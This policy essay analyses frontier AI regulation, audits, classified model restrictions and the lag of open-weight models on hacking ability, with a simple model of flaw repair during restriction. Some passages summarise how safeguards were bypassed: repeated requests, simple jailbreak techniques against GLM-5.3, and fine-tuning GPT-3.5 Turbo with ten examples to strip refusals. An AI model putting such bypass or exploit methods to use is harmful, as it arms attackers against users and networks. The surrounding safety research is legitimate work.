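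An independent committee is better than none, since directors with no management job have less reason to hide bad news. But they still answer to shareholders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board, so he could replace committee members who displeased him.

Financial auditing shows how outside checks can fail. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but no such body inspects AI auditors.

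Illinois has gone further than the accord. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must describe each way a developer has failed to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

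These audits check whether a developer kept its own safety commitments and other duties under the law. They don't assess whether those commitments were strict enough, so a developer with a weak safety plan could pass. Even so, an outsider would learn much more from an Illinois audit than from one under the accord. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

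### What state laws make companies reveal

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must normally send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models, which federal rules mostly don't cover.

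SB 53 handles secrets more carefully than the White House does. A developer may remove passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years. Readers can see that something is missing and question the reason. By contrast, the White House withheld all seven pages of its testing framework.

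However, the developer does not have to publish the full text after the five years, and nobody routinely checks whether it needed to remove anything. The state's attorney general could probably obtain the missing passages in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same rule on redactions. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state has opened registration for developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

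| Rules | In force | What the public gets | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework and risk summaries, with redactions | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Illinois law | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Framework, risk summaries and redacted audit | Annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
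| EU AI Act | Commission's powers from August 2026 | Summary of training data; signatories of the Code publish some risk summaries | Commission can evaluate models | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing required | Auditor chosen by the company | None |

The American penalties are small compared with Europe's. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, while the maximum European fine for a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover is $300 million. The state laws may also miss dangerous models, because they don't cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, even if it is very good at hacking. Starting in 2027, California will review its definition of a covered model every year.

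SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company publicly exaggerated what an auditor had found under the White House accord, California could sue, even though the accord has no penalties.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

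Congress has passed no law that overrides these state acts. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override some of them. Neither measure is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. But pressure can work without a statute, as when Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

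The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed changing it to let states keep stricter rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry group, argues for one national standard because conflicting rules are especially costly for small companies (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

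Schruers's argument fits laws that affect small companies better than it fits these three, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A national standard would still be an improvement if it were demanding enough. No state requires as much as an early draft from June, which would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

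### Whistleblowers, delayed publication and expiry dates

Committees, courts and auditors can miss a problem that an employee knows about. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

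These rules don't cover a salesperson who sees a worrying message, though other California laws may, and they don't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. Because they concern misconduct by developers, they also don't protect a federal official who thinks the government has restricted a model for political reasons. That official could complain to an inspector general, who can pass urgent complaints to the intelligence committees through the head of the agency. But in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back such a complaint, about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, for weeks after the inspector general had found it credible. Congress learned of it because the inspector general told the committees that it existed. A safer rule would let officials send urgent complaints directly to committee members with clearances.

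Dennis Thompson accepts delayed publication, which may make officials more careful because they know the public will eventually judge them. But it comes too late for a company that has already lost its customers, and the officials responsible may have left by then. It works best for information that goes out of date quickly, such as details of a jailbreak the developer has fixed.

An expiry date ends a restriction automatically unless officials can justify renewing it. The legal power behind the NSA's phone programme had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when the public and many members did not know how the agency was using it. In 2015, after a leak had revealed the programme, Congress changed the law instead. Expiry dates are therefore much more useful when the people voting on a renewal know how the power is being used.

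How long a measure lasts before it expires also matters. The June draft's audit rules and its freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A restriction on a single model should expire in weeks, because in that time the developer can add safeguards and rivals may release something similar.

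### A company refused release on classified grounds

A small American developer submits a new model for the government's voluntary review. Officials tell it not to release the model and say their reasons are classified. The developer thinks the officials have made a mistake.

Executive Order 14409 does not let officials block the model, so the developer could release it anyway, but the developer has no right to reasons or an appeal. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned before seeing the final order that an opaque procedure could let an administration use security as a pretext to block a model. The developer could not prove that security was a pretext, and after the June directive it would have reason to fear an export control order if it ignored the request.

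If Commerce did issue such an order, the developer could at least apply for an export licence. Before refusing one, Commerce normally has to give the developer its reasons, as far as national security allows, and 20 days to respond. The developer could then appeal a refusal to an under secretary, but that official works for the same department.

A court would be more independent, but Congress has exempted export control decisions from the law that judges normally use to review agencies. The developer would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It could cite a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. The judges held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. They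 did not give it a right to the classified evidence, so the ruling might help a developer very little if all the evidence against it were classified.

The state laws would not help, because they regulate developers and can't make the federal government explain its decision. The accord would not help much, because officials might reconsider after a good audit report, but nobody under the accord hears appeals. The developer could ask a congressional committee to examine the secret reasons, and a chair with subpoena power might do so, but a small company would compete with many others for the committee's attention.

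A developer would be in a stronger position if the European Commission restricted its model. The Commission would have to state its exact grounds and, unless the matter was urgent, give the developer at least ten working days to respond. The developer could then challenge the restriction in the EU's courts. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled in favour of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen. It held that if officials refuse to show judges their evidence, the judges must decide without it. European courts cannot overturn an American order, so these protections would not help a developer facing one.

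Congress could give the American developer a real remedy without publishing the secret. A law could let one of the developer's engineers and one of its lawyers obtain clearances and see the evidence, and require an evaluator outside Commerce to repeat the test. The restriction would end after 30 days unless a judge extended it. If the secret reason for the restriction were a jailbreak, the engineer could try to reproduce it, then fix it or show that models already on sale would do the same thing.

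## What openness offers and how long restriction can last

A restriction can become pointless even if no court or committee ends it, if a rival publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which anyone can now download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model is good at building complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview was in April.

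### What people gain from openness

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Few developers are open about all of them. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview but kept the weights private. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but usually don't disclose how they assembled the training data.

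Independent checking often needs only documents or hosted access. Readers could tell from Anthropic's account that two flaws explained nearly all of Mythos's success against Firefox, and a researcher with a hosted account can repeat many tests. Studying how a model works inside requires its weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that some safety research depends on them, including some of the institute's own. Weights also let a scientist rerun an experiment on the same model years later, even if the company has changed or retired the hosted version. But most scientific progress spreads through published methods, which don't require weights.

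Defenders mainly need broad access to hosted models. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued at its launch that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, not just the customers of a few closed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already serve some of these people through application schemes, without publishing model weights. Published weights help defenders who can't show their code to another company. For example, a power grid operator in a rival country would refuse a scan by Anthropic but could run GLM-5.3 on its own computers.

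Releasing a model's weights does more for competition than offering hosted access, because any cloud company can then sell the same model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But closed developers took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, so much of the competition may be over cheap, routine work.

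Freedom from a gatekeeper is the one benefit of openness that hosted access can't provide at all. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But the user needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. Gomes cites research finding that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the right kind of chip. Most users of the largest open-weight models will therefore rent them from a hosting company. They are still freer than Fable's customers were, because they can move to another host and keep using the same model.

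Bostrom thinks openness is mostly good in the short term, since sharing something that already exists takes little effort and lets more people use it. He worries more about the long term, because sharing code and research helps followers catch up, and a developer with close rivals may not dare to slow down for safety. For example, a company with a two-year lead can spend six months on extra testing and stay ahead, but a company with a two-month lead can't. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is much less likely to do harm. Developers therefore have little reason to keep their safety research private, even when they are right to withhold a model.

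### Whether restriction drives people to less safe models

The suspension of Fable 5 comes closest to testing Gomes's argument that restrictions push people towards tools that are harder to oversee. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the shutdown as an opportunity for Chinese rivals. Customers who switched to GLM-5.2 got a model with far weaker safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

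It is unclear how many customers moved, and Gomes's other evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled restricted AI chips worth at least $160 million. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Both show that people get around restrictions, but neither shows that the restrictions made anyone less safe.

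The harm from displacement also depends on which users switch models. An accountant who switches from Fable to GLM-5.2 is no more dangerous than before, but a criminal who does so escapes a company that might have noticed him and closed his account. Displacement is therefore a good argument against cutting off a whole hosted model, which sends everyone elsewhere at once. It is a weaker argument against safeguards that block requests for attack code, because most users never run into them.

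The usual reply is that publishing weights is worse, because nobody can reverse it and the built-in safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and none of those techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but AISI's testers also got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by repeating the request a few times.

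Gomes answers that hosted models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service for customising models, with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect the examples customers upload and stop serving the altered model, and Z.ai can't do either for a copy on someone else's computer. Gomes accepts that the benefits of open weights can't be separated from this risk. He would move the controls into the chips, which could record what they run or limit unapproved work. That might help eventually, but many older chips lack such controls, and chips that report their owners' activity raise privacy problems.

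The two arguments are about different decisions, so a developer can accept both. It can offer hosted access as widely as its safeguards allow, so that few people have a reason to leave, and still decline to publish the weights of its most dangerous model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry reports this in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines scores from many cyber tests. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen such tests when it first built the index, and most of them measure how well a model constructs exploits.

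The gap in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a broad index as the current best open-weight model. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

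The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may be training their models for the tests they can see. In July, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months on its own hacking tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

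These figures don't show exactly how long a particular restriction will last. Raschka counted only models the public could use, so a company with a better private model may have a longer lead than they suggest. Mythos Preview is a more direct case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and by 29 September, less than six months later, its own researchers had written that comparable models were within attackers' reach. This was sooner than the forecasts for China that ChinaTalk had collected. "Comparable" is a loose word, however, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free rival sound dangerous. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was still behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

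### What six months of restriction can achieve

Restricting a model can keep its level of ability from attackers at most until an open-weight model matches it. If that takes six months and nobody repairs anything in that time, the restriction only delays attacks by six months. The delay has some value, but the lasting benefit comes from the flaws that defenders fix before attackers can exploit them.

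Suppose the restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that each month defenders repair a share r of those that remain. By the time attackers catch up, the share repaired is:

1 − (1 − r)^L

If L = 6 and defenders fix 5% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about 265 when the open-weight model arrives, leaving about 735 for attackers to use. If they fix 20% a month, they will have fixed about 738, leaving about 262. Both repair rates are illustrative. The table shows the share repaired for other values of L.

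| Months until open-weight models catch up | Repairing 5% a month | Repairing 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 9 | 37% | 87% |
| 12 | 46% | 93% |

Speeding up repairs gets many more flaws fixed than prolonging the restriction does. Slow defenders fix less in a year than fast defenders fix in three months, and they would need about 26 months to match what fast defenders fix in six. Measured against every flaw the model flagged, the open-source repairs that followed Project Glasswing were slower than either rate. A developer that restricts a model without paying for repairs therefore wastes much of the time it gains.

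The gains from waiting also shrink. At the faster rate, defenders fix about 66 flaws in the sixth month but only 17 in the twelfth, while people denied access lose roughly as much each month as before. So even if open-weight models never caught up, continuing the restriction would eventually do more harm than good.

The share of flaws repaired overstates how safe defenders are. If a company's network has ten of these flaws, and each has a 74% chance of being fixed in time, the chance that all ten are fixed is about 5%. A single remaining flaw can let an attacker take over a poorly designed network, though it may not be enough in a well-designed one.

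### What would change the result

Attackers can sometimes learn from a repair before users can install it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the finished update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. If attackers can do this routinely, a flaw should count as fixed in the calculation only when most users have the update. Software makers could reduce the risk by shortening the time between publishing a change and shipping it.

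Models also keep improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. The length of task that the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind. On those figures, when an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one, the newest closed models can already manage tasks twice as long. A developer that gives defenders early access to every new model can therefore keep them about that far ahead for as long as the gap lasts. This is the best reply to the claim that restriction is futile because open models always catch up. But each new model will also find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders will have to keep making repairs.

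The gap may close or widen. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert treats the long-term prospects of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a company that gives it away needs another way to pay for the training. If investors lose patience, the gap could widen without any new rule.

Governments could lengthen L by restricting the release of open weights. Axios reports that Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access. A two-week delay barely changes the result. If every leading open-weight developer waited three months, L would rise from six to nine months, and the slow defenders in the example would fix 37% of the flaws instead of 26%.

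A delay works only if the developers of the best open-weight models comply with it, and those developers are Chinese. By Raschka's method, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States alone banned the publication of powerful weights, the ban would have most of the drawbacks of restriction and almost none of the benefit. Attackers would still have Kimi and GLM, so L would not change, and American users who wanted a model of their own would have to choose a foreign one.

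An agreement with China would be more useful, though harder to get. China has some reason to want one, since its own infrastructure is exposed to whatever Z.ai publishes. It should cover only models that tests show to have dangerous abilities, and it should delay publication rather than forbid it, because researchers and competing businesses can usually wait three months for weights but lose much more if the weights are never released.

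### Resilience and the harms that outrun repair

Resilience is the ability to withstand or recover from an attack, no matter who has the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call it the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how soon its effects arrive.

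The Stimson Center takes a similar view and suggests practical measures, such as paying for faster repairs and watching networks for suspicious behaviour, which can reveal a break-in even when nobody knows which flaw the intruder used. Such measures do not expire after L months, and they leave people free to use open-weight models. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

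The Stimson Center fears that restriction will take money and attention away from resilience. American policy in 2026 partly supports this concern. The administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, while it was building its review of new models. But restriction and resilience don't have to compete. Anthropic paid for scans and repairs during the months when Mythos was restricted. In the formula, restriction provides L and resilience raises r, and neither achieves much if the other is close to zero.

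Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's own premise that organisations change slowly is a problem for resilience, because it applies to hospitals and water companies too. A small criminal group, however, can start using a new model the day it comes out.

For some equipment, r is close to zero no matter how much anyone spends. An industry expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap attack tools to do the most damage to industrial controls, security cameras, door-entry panels and heating systems. Owners of these devices rarely update them and often don't know how many they have. Six months of warning won't get the devices repaired, but it may be enough time to disconnect the most important ones from the internet.

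Biological threats are harder still to defend against, and restrictions mostly postpone the danger from a new virus. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Companies that make DNA can check their orders for dangerous sequences, and cleaner indoor air would slow many infections, but neither would reliably stop a determined attacker.

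Delay can still be valuable when the harm is large enough. As an invented example, suppose that publishing a model's weights would add 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. Waiting six months would prevent $5 billion of expected harm (0.0005 × $10 trillion), even if nobody used the time to prepare. The benefit would end as soon as another developer published a similar model, so this kind of restriction depends more than any other kind on open-weight developers cooperating. They should test whether a model helps people make biological weapons before they publish it, and withhold the weights if it fails, even if they publish models whose only dangerous skill is finding flaws in browsers.
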